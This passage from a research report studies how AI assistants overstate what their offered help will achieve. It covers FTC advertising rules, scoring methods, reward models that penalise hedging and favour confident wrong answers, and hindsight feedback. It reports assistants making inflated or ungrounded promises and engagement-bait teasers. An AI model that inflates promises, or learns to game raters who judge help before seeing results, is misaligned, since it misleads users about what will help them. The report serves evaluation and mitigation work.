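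This is stricter than the inflation gap, which averages over readers. Suppose a routine works for 30% of those who do it, and 70 out of 100 readers correctly infer 30% from the offer while the other 30 infer 90%. The average inference is 48%, which gives a moderate gap of 0.18, even though 30 readers are wrong by 60 points. A score for offers should include the spread of readers' answers as well as the average, particularly for words like "possible".

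The FTC also considers the intended audience, and notes that terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure. By the same reasoning, people who get migraines are better test readers for a migraine offer than office workers without a headache. A seller who makes first contact through a deceptive claim may violate the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. So if an assistant offers an "instant hack" and admits after the user says yes that it "may not work for everyone", the offer should be scored on the first message.

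Sellers can defend some exaggeration as puffery, meaning claims so obviously inflated that ordinary consumers don't take them seriously. This defence failed for the seller of a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle". The FTC accepted that people use "miracle" loosely, but concluded that the word, alongside the seller's other gross exaggerations, would make consumers more inclined to believe the antenna was superior.

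One can test whether a phrase in an offer is puffery by showing some readers "a 1-minute routine for migraine" and others "an instant migraine hack". If both groups infer a 20% chance of success, the second phrase is puffery, but if the second group infers 50%, readers are treating it as a claim. The first section raised the objection that users may discount such language as they do advertising copy. This experiment would measure whether they do, and by how much.

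Separately, the FTC's 1984 statement on advertising substantiation requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims, including implied ones, before they publish them. How much evidence is reasonable depends on, among other things, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true and the cost of finding out. Evidence found later may persuade the FTC not to bring a case, but it doesn't replace the evidence the advertiser should have had before publishing.

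Under this rule, an assistant must have grounds for the claims it makes in an offer. ChatGPT's claim to Allan Brooks about an automatic flag would fail because ChatGPT had no grounds for it, even if it happened to be true. Measuring the inflation gap requires the outcomes of many offers, but a grader can check the grounds for a single offer straight away.

The staff guidance for health products applies these principles to cases that closely resemble the problems with assistants' offers. In one, an advertisement for infant formula includes a chart of colicky babies crying less as they get older. The chart wrongly implies that the formula caused the improvement, which confuses the success rate with the added benefit. In another, a supplement relieves fatigue caused by a mineral deficiency that fewer than 2% of the audience have, so the seller should limit the claim to those people. In a third,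 users of a slimming product lost an average of 12 pounds while also dieting and exercising.

FTC staff also consider it inadequate to say that a product "may" have a benefit or "helps" to achieve it, and they expect consumers to hear "promising" and "preliminary" as praise. The first section argued that readers should infer weaker evidence from "may ease" than from "stop". Given the FTC guidance, it isn't safe to assume that most people do, or that they adjust their expectations enough.

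These rules apply to sellers, and the guidance itself is not legally binding. A developer can use the method without deciding whether a free tip in a chat legally counts as advertising.

### Scoring 100 offers

Suppose that 100 users accept an offer of help with a headache, and that all of them report what happened. The numbers are invented.

| Wording | Offers | Chance readers infer | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
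|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Will stop it" | 40 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| "Should help" | 40 | 0.70 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| "May help a little" | 20 | 0.40 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| All | 100 | 0.72 | 33 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Readers expected 72 successes and users got 33, so the inflation gap is 0.72 − 0.33 = 0.39. The "will stop it" offers account for 26 of the 39 missing successes, although they make up two fifths of the sample.

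For the Brier score, a "will stop it" offer contributes $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ when it succeeds and $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$ when it fails, and the other offers work the same way:

$$\frac{(10 \times 0.01 + 30 \times 0.81) + (16 \times 0.09 + 24 \times 0.49) + (7 \times 0.36 + 13 \times 0.16)}{100} = 0.422$$

If every offer had implied a 33% chance of success, the score would have been 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.221, which is much better. The assistant would therefore have informed its users more accurately by making the same modest offer to everyone.

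The most boldly worded offers also succeeded least often. The AUROC is 0.44, where guessing would give 0.5, so a user who chose the most confident offers would have done a little worse than one who chose at random. With only 40 offers in each of the two larger groups, this could be due to chance. A difference as large as that between 25% and 40% would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take roughly 150 offers of each kind. The overall gap is much more certain, with a 95% interval of about 0.30 to 0.48 if we take the readers' numbers as given.

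The order may also be reversed because the two phrases promise different outcomes. An offer worded "will stop it" succeeds only if the headache ends, while one worded "should help" succeeds if the pain eases. Suppose the 40 routines offered with "will stop it" ended 10 headaches and eased 10 more. They would have helped half of the users, compared with 40% for "should help". The assistant would then have used its stronger wording for its more effective routines and still promised far too much. Telling these explanations apart requires scoring each offer twice, once against its own promise and once against an outcome common to all offers.

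Duan and colleagues' method, called VOCAL, offers a way to find out what each phrase ought to mean. It gives each phrase a value $c$ and chooses the values that best explain which of a model's answers were correct. If a phrase appears alone in $n$ replies and $k$ of them succeed, the method minimises

$$-k \ln c - (n-k)\ln(1-c),$$

and the minimum is at $c = k/n$. Before any smoothing, the value is just the phrase's success rate, which for the invented offers is 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35. The difference between the value readers infer and the fitted value is the amount by which the phrase is inflated. Replacing the readers' values with the fitted ones lowers the Brier score to 0.217, hardly better than the 0.221 for a constant 33%. The choice of phrase therefore carried almost no information about which routines would work.

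VOCAL also pulls the values of similar phrases towards each other, which helps with rare phrases. For example, a developer might have thousands of cases of "guaranteed" but only a few of "foolproof". However, Duan and colleagues tested the method on exam-style questions and prompted the models to express uncertainty in their replies. Nobody seems to have fitted such values to offers.

### Existing detectors of overconfident advice

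The largest relevant study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A smaller model screened out most of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on several scales, including how far a conversation could distort the user's view of reality.

Inappropriate confidence is one criterion within that scale and is not counted separately. The judge's instructions list warning signs such as "definitely", "guaranteed" and specific numerical probabilities, when the subject is uncertain. They also treat confident predictions of people's behaviour, such as that a man "will break within 7–10 days", as factual claims. Sharma and colleagues found that false precision, or detail about things nobody can know, was the second most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, after flattering agreement.

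Some overstated offers would match these criteria, but many would not. The instructions exclude failed tasks, such as incorrect code, and bad advice on subjective matters, such as career choices, so an offer to fix a bug that the assistant can't fix would fall outside the scale. The judge might also treat a calibrated offer, such as "This works for about 30% of people", as suspicious because it contains a probability, even if trials support the figure. A detector for offers would need to check where the number came from.

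Sharma and colleagues checked the judge against 350 ratings by one person, covering 50 conversations on seven scales. The judge gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks because there are only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a judge that always gave "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The check also covered only whole scales, so it doesn't show how well the judge detects inappropriate confidence.

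The rate of severe potential for distortion, 0.076% of conversations, does not measure how often Claude overstates its offers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the severe level with persecution stories and claims of divine identity. An overconfident headache tip would probably get a lower rating or never reach the judge.

Other detectors measure the wording without checking the facts. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) records whether real replies contain hedges or strong assertions of certainty, and states that these measures do not test accuracy. One person audited the study's detectors of users' behaviour and judged 89% of the cases flagged as checking and 92% of those flagged as challenging to be correct. Those figures don't apply to the confidence cues, and they don't measure how many cases the detectors missed.

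An offer detector would need a similar audit, because false alarms can outnumber correct flags when badly inflated offers are rare. Suppose 10 offers in 1,000 are badly inflated. A detector that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 19 offers, about 10 of them wrongly.

User complaints are another source of evidence. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts failures that users reported when they delegated work to AI agents. It puts 237 of them, or 3.6%, under "confidence miscalibration", which means expressing more certainty than warranted, as when an agent confidently returned wrong answers. Because the 3.6% is a share of reported failures, it doesn't show how often the problem occurs across all tasks. The category also concerns finished work more than offers.

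Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, showed 17 licensed therapists conversations from May 2024 in which ChatGPT, Pi and Replika responded to two invented clients. The therapists found some opinions and suggestions too strongly framed, the tone too directive and much of the advice generic. Their complaints about strong framing were mostly about judgements, such as criticism of a client's girlfriend after hearing one side, and language that sounded like a diagnosis. One therapist, though, asked what happens if the person does everything the chatbot suggested and it doesn't work.

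Scholich and colleagues also counted what the therapists and seven chatbots did in reply to the same messages. The chatbots made 7.4 suggestions on average, compared with 3.0 for the therapists, and reassured the client 1.6 times, compared with 0.2. But the chatbots wrote about 3.6 times as many words. Per thousand words, they made fewer suggestions than the therapists (about 5 against 8) and gave about twice as much reassurance (1.1 against 0.5). Reassurance here includes raising the client's confidence about how a problem will turn out, which is close to implied efficacy. These chatbots are long superseded and the counts are small, but the coding scheme could be useful for newer chatbots.

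### Where the scores could go wrong

Most tips have no reference success rate. Nobody has run a trial of the three-minute hack or the hairdresser's mistake, and model forecasts, discussed in the previous section, are uncertain. A rough limit can sometimes show that an offer is overstated even when the true rate is unknown. In the pooled trials from the first section, a triple painkiller ended 28.5% of tension-type headaches within two hours. If readers infer a 90% chance of relief from an offer of a five-minute breathing routine, the offer is almost certainly overstated.

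When no limit is available, the substantiation rule is the better test. The grader asks whether the assistant had grounds for the strength of its wording, and marks "foolproof" as unsupported without having to prove that the method fails. The required grounds can vary with the stakes, as they do for the FTC. Common experience may be enough for a hair tip, while a claim that something stops migraines needs trials. The result is a count of unsupported offers, which is useful but can't be converted into an inflation gap.

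Outcomes are also missing for most users. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had acted on false beliefs. They consider this a probable lower bound because users may not return to say what happened. Missing reports can bias a success rate in either direction. Suppose 1,000 people accept an offer and 250 (25%) get the result. If 40% of the successes and 10% of the failures report back, the apparent success rate is 57%. If the reporting rates are reversed, it is 8%.

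Even when some users don't report their outcomes, we can calculate limits on the true success rate. Suppose the 100 users in the worked example were half of a group of 200, and the other half received the same mix of offers but never reported back. The true success rate would be 16.5% if every silent user failed and 66.5% if every silent user succeeded. Readers inferred 72% on average, so the offers were overstated even at the upper limit, but the gap could be anywhere from 0.055 to 0.555. Following up a random sample would narrow this range much more than collecting further voluntary reports. The high return rate in the UK trial of GPT-4o's advice showed that such follow-up is feasible with recruited participants.

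The success rate among people who accept an offer doesn't show how well the help would have worked for everyone who was offered it, and bold wording may attract people with more severe problems. To compare two wordings fairly, a developer would have to assign them at random and track everyone who saw either one, including those who declined.

Satisfaction ratings can't replace outcomes as a measure of whether an offer was overstated. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. If the same is true of offers, a bold promise could raise users' ratings of a suggested routine even if it didn't help them.

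Vague offers such as "this could change how you think about headaches" can escape scoring because no outcome would show them to be false. If graders drop such offers, an assistant can improve its score by becoming vaguer. Graders should therefore report how many offers they could not score, and ask readers whether they inferred a concrete result. If most readers take the headache offer to mean relief from headaches, graders can score it as a promise of relief. A later section covers a set of categories for misleading language that could help sort these cases.

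Judge models could replace human readers cheaply, but they assign different probabilities to some expressions. Petridis and colleagues prompted 19 models for the probability conveyed by 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their estimates matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other expressions, the models' estimates were higher. The difference was largest for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people.

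A judge with this bias would most heavily penalize an assistant that hedges. If an assistant describes its tips as "possible" remedies and they work 37% of the time, the average human reader is correctly informed, but the judge reports an inflation gap of 0.14. The judge would not penalize an assistant in this way for calling every tip "certain", because models and people interpret that word alike. The models also missed most of the difference between "likely to work" and "unlikely to fail", since the probabilities they gave for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96%.

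A judge's beliefs about the remedy can also affect how it reads an offer. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a higher probability to the same expression when they believe the statement it accompanies, and that this effect is much larger than in people. A judge that believes breathing exercises work may therefore read "may help" as a stronger promise than a judge that doubts them. Tying the judge's scale to human data can partly correct this. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does so for its judge's ratings of how decisive an answer sounds, using a review of how people interpret 35 common expressions.

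A judge can agree well with people and still measure a pattern incorrectly. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tested whether language models and other toxicity classifiers reproduce the patterns found in human labels, such as how toxicity changes as a thread gets deeper. In each of seven collections of comments, the labeller that agreed best with people still distorted at least one pattern by more than three standard errors. Labellers with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed a pattern's direction, but that level can be hard to reach when the judgement is subtle. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a model that classified users' messages as collaborative or directive reached a kappa of only 0.20 to 0.40 against the human consensus, depending on the task, and the human annotators reached only 0.51 among themselves.

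The human check has to cover every kind of wording, because the aim is to measure how the gap varies with the boldness of the offer. A random sample might contain hundreds of offers with "should help" and two with "foolproof". If people read 100 of each, the developer could see whether the judge's errors differ between them and correct each kind separately. A single correction for all offers might make the estimates less accurate. In the toxicity study, a statistical correction more than doubled one model's estimate of how fast toxicity rises with each level of reply, moving it further from the human figure.

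## Do reward models prefer confident offers?

If reward models give high scores to replies that promise a lot, training on those scores could teach an assistant to overstate its offers. Reward models could do this by penalising hedging ("I'm not sure, but"), rewarding strong certainty ("I'm 100% certain"), or rewarding inflated offers in particular ("an instant migraine hack"). For answers to factual questions, there is good evidence that reward models penalise hedging and mixed evidence that they reward certainty. Nobody seems to have tested whether they reward inflated offers.

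A penalty on hedging could be enough to produce many overstated offers. "A 5-minute routine to stop a headache" has no words expressing certainty, but it is overstated because it lacks a qualification such as "may" or "for some people". An assistant that had learned only to drop qualifications could easily write it. That assistant would have no special reason to add "instant" or "foolproof", so those words need another explanation.

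### Early evidence

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The study paired questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" with about 30 common ways of opening an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the formula in the first section, a reply scoring 4.03 would beat one scoring 0.82 in 96% of comparisons and one scoring −1.86 in 99.7%. This reward model penalised expressions of certainty as well as hedges, though it penalised hedges more.

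Zhou and colleagues found the same order, but much weaker, in the preference data behind this reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. The raters seem to have mildly disliked hedging, but they don't seem to have preferred emphatic certainty.

Readers may not notice much difference between plain and emphatic wording. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw only the opening of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. After a hedge, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. If people read offers the same way, a reward model that favours plain wording is also rewarding offers that sound confident.

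In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added confidence scores to the end of replies from a standard test set for reward models. Two copies of a reply differed only in this score, which was between 7 and 10 in one copy and between 0 and 3 in the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even for replies the test set marked as the worse of a pair.

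This result could equally reflect a reward for certainty or a penalty on hedging, because the comparison was between a high number and a low one, with no version that left the number out. "Confidence: 2" is a severe hedge, so a reward model that penalized hedges but did not reward certainty would give the same result.

### Leng and colleagues' fix

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better reply of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the stated confidence $s$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and scores the remaining text. If that score is $\hat r$ and the running average of recent scores is $\bar r$, the assistant receives

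$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5) = \bar r + 2s(\hat r - \bar r)$$

An assistant that states zero confidence gets the average reward, however good its answer is. Stating full confidence doubles the reward's distance above or below that average. If the assistant doesn't state its confidence, $s$ defaults to 0.5 and the reward doesn't change. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer is better than average.

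Leng and colleagues tested both corrections on two small models. When Llama3-8B answered common-sense questions directly, its expected calibration error was 0.173 after ordinary training, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted score. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 77%, and scores for general conversation hardly changed. The model's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but it didn't get much better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures and which stayed between 0.56 and 0.58. On maths problems that it had to answer without showing its working, the model was right only 10 to 12% of the time, and the two corrections reduced the calibration error only from 0.88 to 0.84 and 0.80 respectively.

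Applying the second correction to offers raises two difficulties. First, the reward is linear in $s$, so an assistant that expects its answer to be even slightly better than average maximizes its expected reward by claiming full confidence, and has no incentive to say 60% when it means 60%. Second, the correction uses the reward model's score to measure quality. If a headache routine scores high because it reads well, the correction will encourage the assistant to be confident about the routine whether or not it works. Retraining the reward model has a similar weakness, because it relies on existing labels of which reply in each pair was better, and those labels may also reflect how well a routine reads.

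### Reward models in 2026

Newer reward models still penalise hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models in March, including the one then leading a major benchmark and the old OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. It compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions about maths, common sense and general knowledge. A good reward model should rank these answers as OpenAI's Model Spec does, with a direct correct answer first and a direct wrong one last.

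When an answer was wrong, the reward models mostly preferred the direct version to the hedged one. They also picked a correct answer over a direct wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer was hedged. Across the five models and four benchmarks, hedged correct answers won only about 44% of these comparisons, so a reward model would more often than not have steered training towards the confident mistake.

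| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | The same after repair | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | The same after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 34% | 46% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
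| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

The percentages are averages over the four benchmarks, with one exception to the overall pattern. On one set of general-knowledge questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time even before the repair. The OpenAssistant model lost the least accuracy, but it was already close to guessing on these questions.

The repair works on the reward model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$ for each reply. Fein and colleagues averaged this activity over hedged answers and over direct answers, and took the difference as the direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents hedging. After scaling $\mathbf{p}$ to length 1, they removed that component from every reply before scoring it:

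$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

This repair needs no retraining, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The repaired models still tended to prefer the direct version on questions where they could identify the correct answer, and tended to prefer the hedged version where they couldn't. The blanket penalty on hedging had obscured some existing ability to distinguish which answers deserved confidence.

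Removing a preference for confidence can also destroy information. In a second test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the reward models preferred higher labels on questions the models got right. At full strength, a similar repair raised the correlation between preferring higher labels and being right from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. A developer would have to tune the repair for each reward model.

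It is unclear how far these findings apply to offers. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses the assistant's own doubt, but "this helps about three people in ten" states a fact about the remedy, and a reward model might score it well for being informative. The questions also had known answers. A reward model that can identify a correct sum may be unable to judge how often a breathing exercise stops a headache. If so, a repair would remove the penalty on hedging without making the model favor accurate estimates.

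### Removing one bias can strengthen another

In May 2026, an overlapping group of researchers showed in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias in a reward model can worsen another (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted points for every token to discourage long replies. Under the heaviest penalty, the average reply shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed these declines.

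Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalising length discourages hedging, because hedges add words. In a closing offer such as "I can give you a routine to stop the headache, though it helps only some people", the qualification is the easiest part to cut. OpenAI's March 2026 update against teaser-style phrasing might, as a side effect, have replaced the banned phrases with bolder promises, but there is no public evidence either way.

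The control runs in this experiment count against the idea that reward models make assistants overconfident. Without the length penalty, training did not change the model's stated confidence, even though hedges had lowered the same reward model's accuracy by 27 points in Fein and colleagues' test. So a reward model can penalise hedging without making the assistant trained on it sound surer. The starting model was already tuned for chat, however, and may have had few hedges left for training to remove. Zhou and colleagues compared earlier stages of training in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families and found that models hedged more often than they expressed certainty before RLHF and did the reverse afterwards.

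Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of test replies can't always distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply. The outcome depends on the replies the assistant writes after training, which the test set doesn't contain. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. When they re-tested the length version of Fein and colleagues' repair by using it to pick the best of many candidate replies, it improved the results for four of five reward models and worsened them for the fifth.

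### AI judges that favour hedging

Some AI judges favour hedging. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* that when an AI judge chose between pairs of replies about images, the replies it preferred contained 1.48 times as many hedges as those it rejected. A model trained on these choices hedged 2.3 times as often as before.

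Liang and colleagues also edited 96 replies, changing "there is" to "there appears to be" and adding stock phrases such as "Based on the visual information in the image". The edits added no claims about the image, but the average score rose with all three judges, by 0.20 with Gemini-3.8-Flash and by 0.17 with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. Because the edits combined hedges with stock phrases, the experiment can't show which raised the scores.

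These results don't contradict the reward-model tests, because the tasks were so different. The judges scoring the edited replies were checking for things that weren't in the picture, and "there appears to be a dog" is a safer statement than "there is a dog". "There appears to be" is also a much milder hedge than "I'm not entirely sure". But the experiment shows that a preference for confidence isn't inherent in training on AI feedback. A developer who had a judge check for unsupported promises might well get more modest offers, or might get an assistant that adds "may" to every offer, even those that don't need it, such as an offer to make a table.

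### Human and AI labels

The labels used to train reward models may come from people, AI judges or both, and the two groups can treat uncertainty differently. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that AI judges marking answers to questions were biased against expressions of uncertainty, but human judges were not. The human judges were right 87.3% of the time both for answers with expressions of certainty and for answers with no such wording. They were concentrating on whether the answer was correct. Someone comparing two closing offers can't check whether either is accurate, because nobody has tried the help yet, so they may judge the offers by how they sound.

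When people vote on whole replies, they tend to favour confident ones. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,000 conversations from 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two replies and vote for the better one. An AI model marked which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait. Each trait's score is the agreement between marks and votes, beyond chance, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait differed. Scores run from −1 to 1. Making more confident statements scored 0.10, and admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05.

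If one reply was more confident in every pair, a score of 0.10 means voters chose it 55% of the time. If the replies differed in confidence in only half the pairs, voters chose the more confident one in 60% of those. Either way the preference is modest, and it may not be for confidence itself. Factual correctness scored 0.11, and correct answers are probably more confident on average, so voters may have been favoring correctness.

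Ending with a follow-up question scored −0.03, so voters slightly disfavoured it. The preference could be stronger than the score suggests. If only one pair in five differed in this respect, voters chose the reply with the closing question in about 42% of those pairs. This counts against the view that assistants make closing offers because raters like them. However, many offers are statements ("If you want, I can..."), which the AI model may not have counted as questions, and the votes predate the teasers of 2026.

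Findeis and colleagues also analysed 10,000 pairs that experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo had each labelled. All three favoured much the same traits, but experts did so least strongly and GPT-4 Turbo most strongly. The differences were largest for traits such as length and formatting. For confidence, they were at most about 0.06 on the same scale. AI labels may therefore exaggerate people's existing preferences, but there is no sign in this dataset that they add a strong preference for confidence.

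*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a small hint about how reward models score closing lines. It presents a reward model whose score is a sum over features that people can inspect. One feature that raises the score responds to "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", but also to warnings about sharing sensitive information and to calls for respect, so it probably tracks a considerate tone. The closing line promises no result, so we can't infer from this whether the reward model would favour a bigger promise.

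### Other explanations for inflated offers

Companies may have selected for endings that keep people talking. OpenAI has said that it looks at whether users return, and a teaser that withholds a tip gives the user a reason to reply. If a company compared two versions of an assistant and kept the one with more replies or return visits, it could make teasers more common without intending to. This explanation fits lines like "one very specific mistake stylists make" better than a reward for confidence does, because such lines invite a reply by withholding information. But no public evidence shows that these measures influenced how ChatGPT words its offers.

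Public leaderboards could have a similar effect. Findeis and colleagues compared the public release of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with an experimental version that competed on Chatbot Arena. The Arena version was more enthusiastic and more engaging in almost every comparison, with scores of 0.95 for both traits. It was almost as willing to admit uncertainty, with a score of −0.03. An assistant can evidently become much more enthusiastic without hedging less, so researchers who measure only hedging could miss a change in its offers.

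Imitation is another possible cause. Language models learn from web text, including self-help articles and advertisements, where "life-changing hack" and "foolproof method" are stock phrases. An assistant that has just given advice about headaches or hair may continue in the style of pages that give such advice. Zhou and colleagues' finding that models hedge more before RLHF counts slightly against this, but they tested exam questions, which are more likely to elicit the style of textbooks than of advertisements. Imitation and reward could also work together, with models learning the phrases from web text and the reward model determining which ones they keep using.

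The hidden instructions that companies give their assistants about tone and format could also be responsible. Even a harmless instruction like "suggest a useful next step" would produce an offer at the end of every reply, and "be enthusiastic" could lead the assistant to overstate what the offer would achieve. OpenAI's update came within two weeks of the model's launch, which is quick enough for a change of instructions but doesn't rule out further training.

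Finally, the assistant may actually expect its help to work. In the coding experiments, forecasts were far too high even when the researchers asked for a careful estimate, so an offer could overstate the likely result and still match what the assistant expects.

These explanations are all conjecture when applied to offers, but they imply different things. If instructions cause inflated offers, the offers should become rarer when developers use the same model without those instructions. If the cause is imitation, a model should make inflated offers even before any preference training, when given a conversation to continue. If the cause is engagement measures, inflated offers should have become more common after the company began using those measures to choose between versions of the model, though only the company can check this.

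### The missing test

The direct way to find out whether reward models favour inflated offers is to give them identical answers that differ only in what the closing offer promises. Nobody appears to have published such a test. For a headache question, the endings might be:

| Closing offer | Compared with the plain promise, it tests |
|---|---|
| "I can give you a routine that stops a headache." | (the plain promise) |
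| "I can give you a routine that may stop a headache." | A penalty on hedging |
| "I can give you a routine that is certain to stop a headache." | A reward for certainty |
| "I can give you a routine that eases a headache." | A reward for a larger promised effect |
| "I can give you a routine that stops three headaches in ten." | The cost of stating a success rate |

The endings should be about equally long, because length also affects reward models' scores. The test should cover hundreds of requests and several reward models, and it could adapt existing methods. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how far a reward model's preference moves when a reply's tone, length or formatting changes but its content doesn't. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a feature to one reply and removes it from another, then checks that the two scores move in opposite directions.

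*DynaCF* treats any movement as a fault, since the content hasn't changed. But a promised success rate is part of the content, so a good reward model should favour the bold offer when the help nearly always works and the modest offer when it seldom does. The test therefore needs both kinds of help. Let $d_{\text{high}}$ be the average lead of the bold ending over the modest one for help that nearly always works, such as putting figures in a table, and let $d_{\text{low}}$ be the average lead for help that seldom works. A good reward model would have a positive $d_{\text{high}}$ and a negative $d_{\text{low}}$. If both were positive and about equal, the reward model would be favouring bold wording regardless of the facts. It would be favouring inflated offers in particular only if $d_{\text{low}}$ were positive and larger than $d_{\text{high}}$.

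The size of the lead matters as well as its direction. In the usual form of RLHF, training that ran to its theoretical end point would multiply the odds of one reply over another by

$$e^{\,d/\beta}$$

where $d$ is the difference in reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues used $\beta = 0.02$. With that value, a lead of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. If the assistant had to choose between a bold and a modest ending and began by choosing the bold one 5% of the time, it would finish by choosing it 89% of the time. Real training stops well short of this, and the control runs in which stated confidence didn't rise are a warning against taking the formula too literally. But a lead too small to notice in a table of results could still change most of an assistant's offers.

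A second stage would test the reward model on replies that an assistant actually writes. For each request, the assistant would write 64 replies, the reward model would score them, and readers would judge how much each closing offer promises. If the offers in the highest-scoring replies promise more than the average, the reward model is selecting for bolder offers. Outsiders could run both stages cheaply on open reward models such as Skywork's. The reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are private, so only their developers can test them this way.

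## What happens when help is rated before its outcome is known?

Raters usually judge an offer before anyone has tried the help, so they have to predict its result, mostly from what the assistant tells them. Describing a headache routine as more effective can therefore raise the rating without ending any more headaches, and training on such ratings may teach the assistant to raise expectations. This could happen even without the bias against hedging described in the previous section, because raters who care only about results will still reward an inflated promise if they believe it.

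*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), a position paper, calls the wider reliance on immediate satisfaction "alignment myopia". Liang, Hu and colleagues at Princeton University ran the most direct experiments. In *RLHS* (2025), they compared ordinary ratings with hindsight feedback, which a rater gives after seeing the real or simulated outcome of the help. They studied recommendations to shoppers, diners and students, not closing offers.

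### Rating a prediction or an outcome

Liang and colleagues define the foresight value of a conversation as the benefit the user expects from it, given what they now believe. In slightly simplified notation,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[\,U(s, z)\,]$$

Here $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what they then believe about the state of the world $s$, and $U(s, z)$ is the average benefit they would get by acting on $z$ in that world. The hindsight value averages the same benefit over a simulator's estimate of the world, $P$, which doesn't depend on what the assistant said:

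$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[\,U(s, z)\,]$$

The user's state of mind still affects the hindsight value, because it determines what they do. A persuasive assistant can change whether somebody tries a routine, but not how well the routine works for those who try it.

In an invented example, relief from a headache is worth 1 point, and trying the routine subtracts 0.4 points because the user puts off taking a painkiller. The routine works 30% of the time. The user believes whatever chance the offer implies and tries the routine if that chance is above 40%.

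| Chance the offer implies | User tries it? | Foresight value | True average benefit | Hindsight value if the simulator assumes 20% | Hindsight value if the simulator assumes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | Yes | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Ratings given before the outcome is known are higher for the 80% promise, although the user is better off with the honest offer. Ratings based on simulated outcomes are higher for the honest offer, even if the simulator wrongly assumes a 20% success rate. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that even an inaccurate simulator can remove the incentive to mislead, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant gains nothing by giving the user false expectations.

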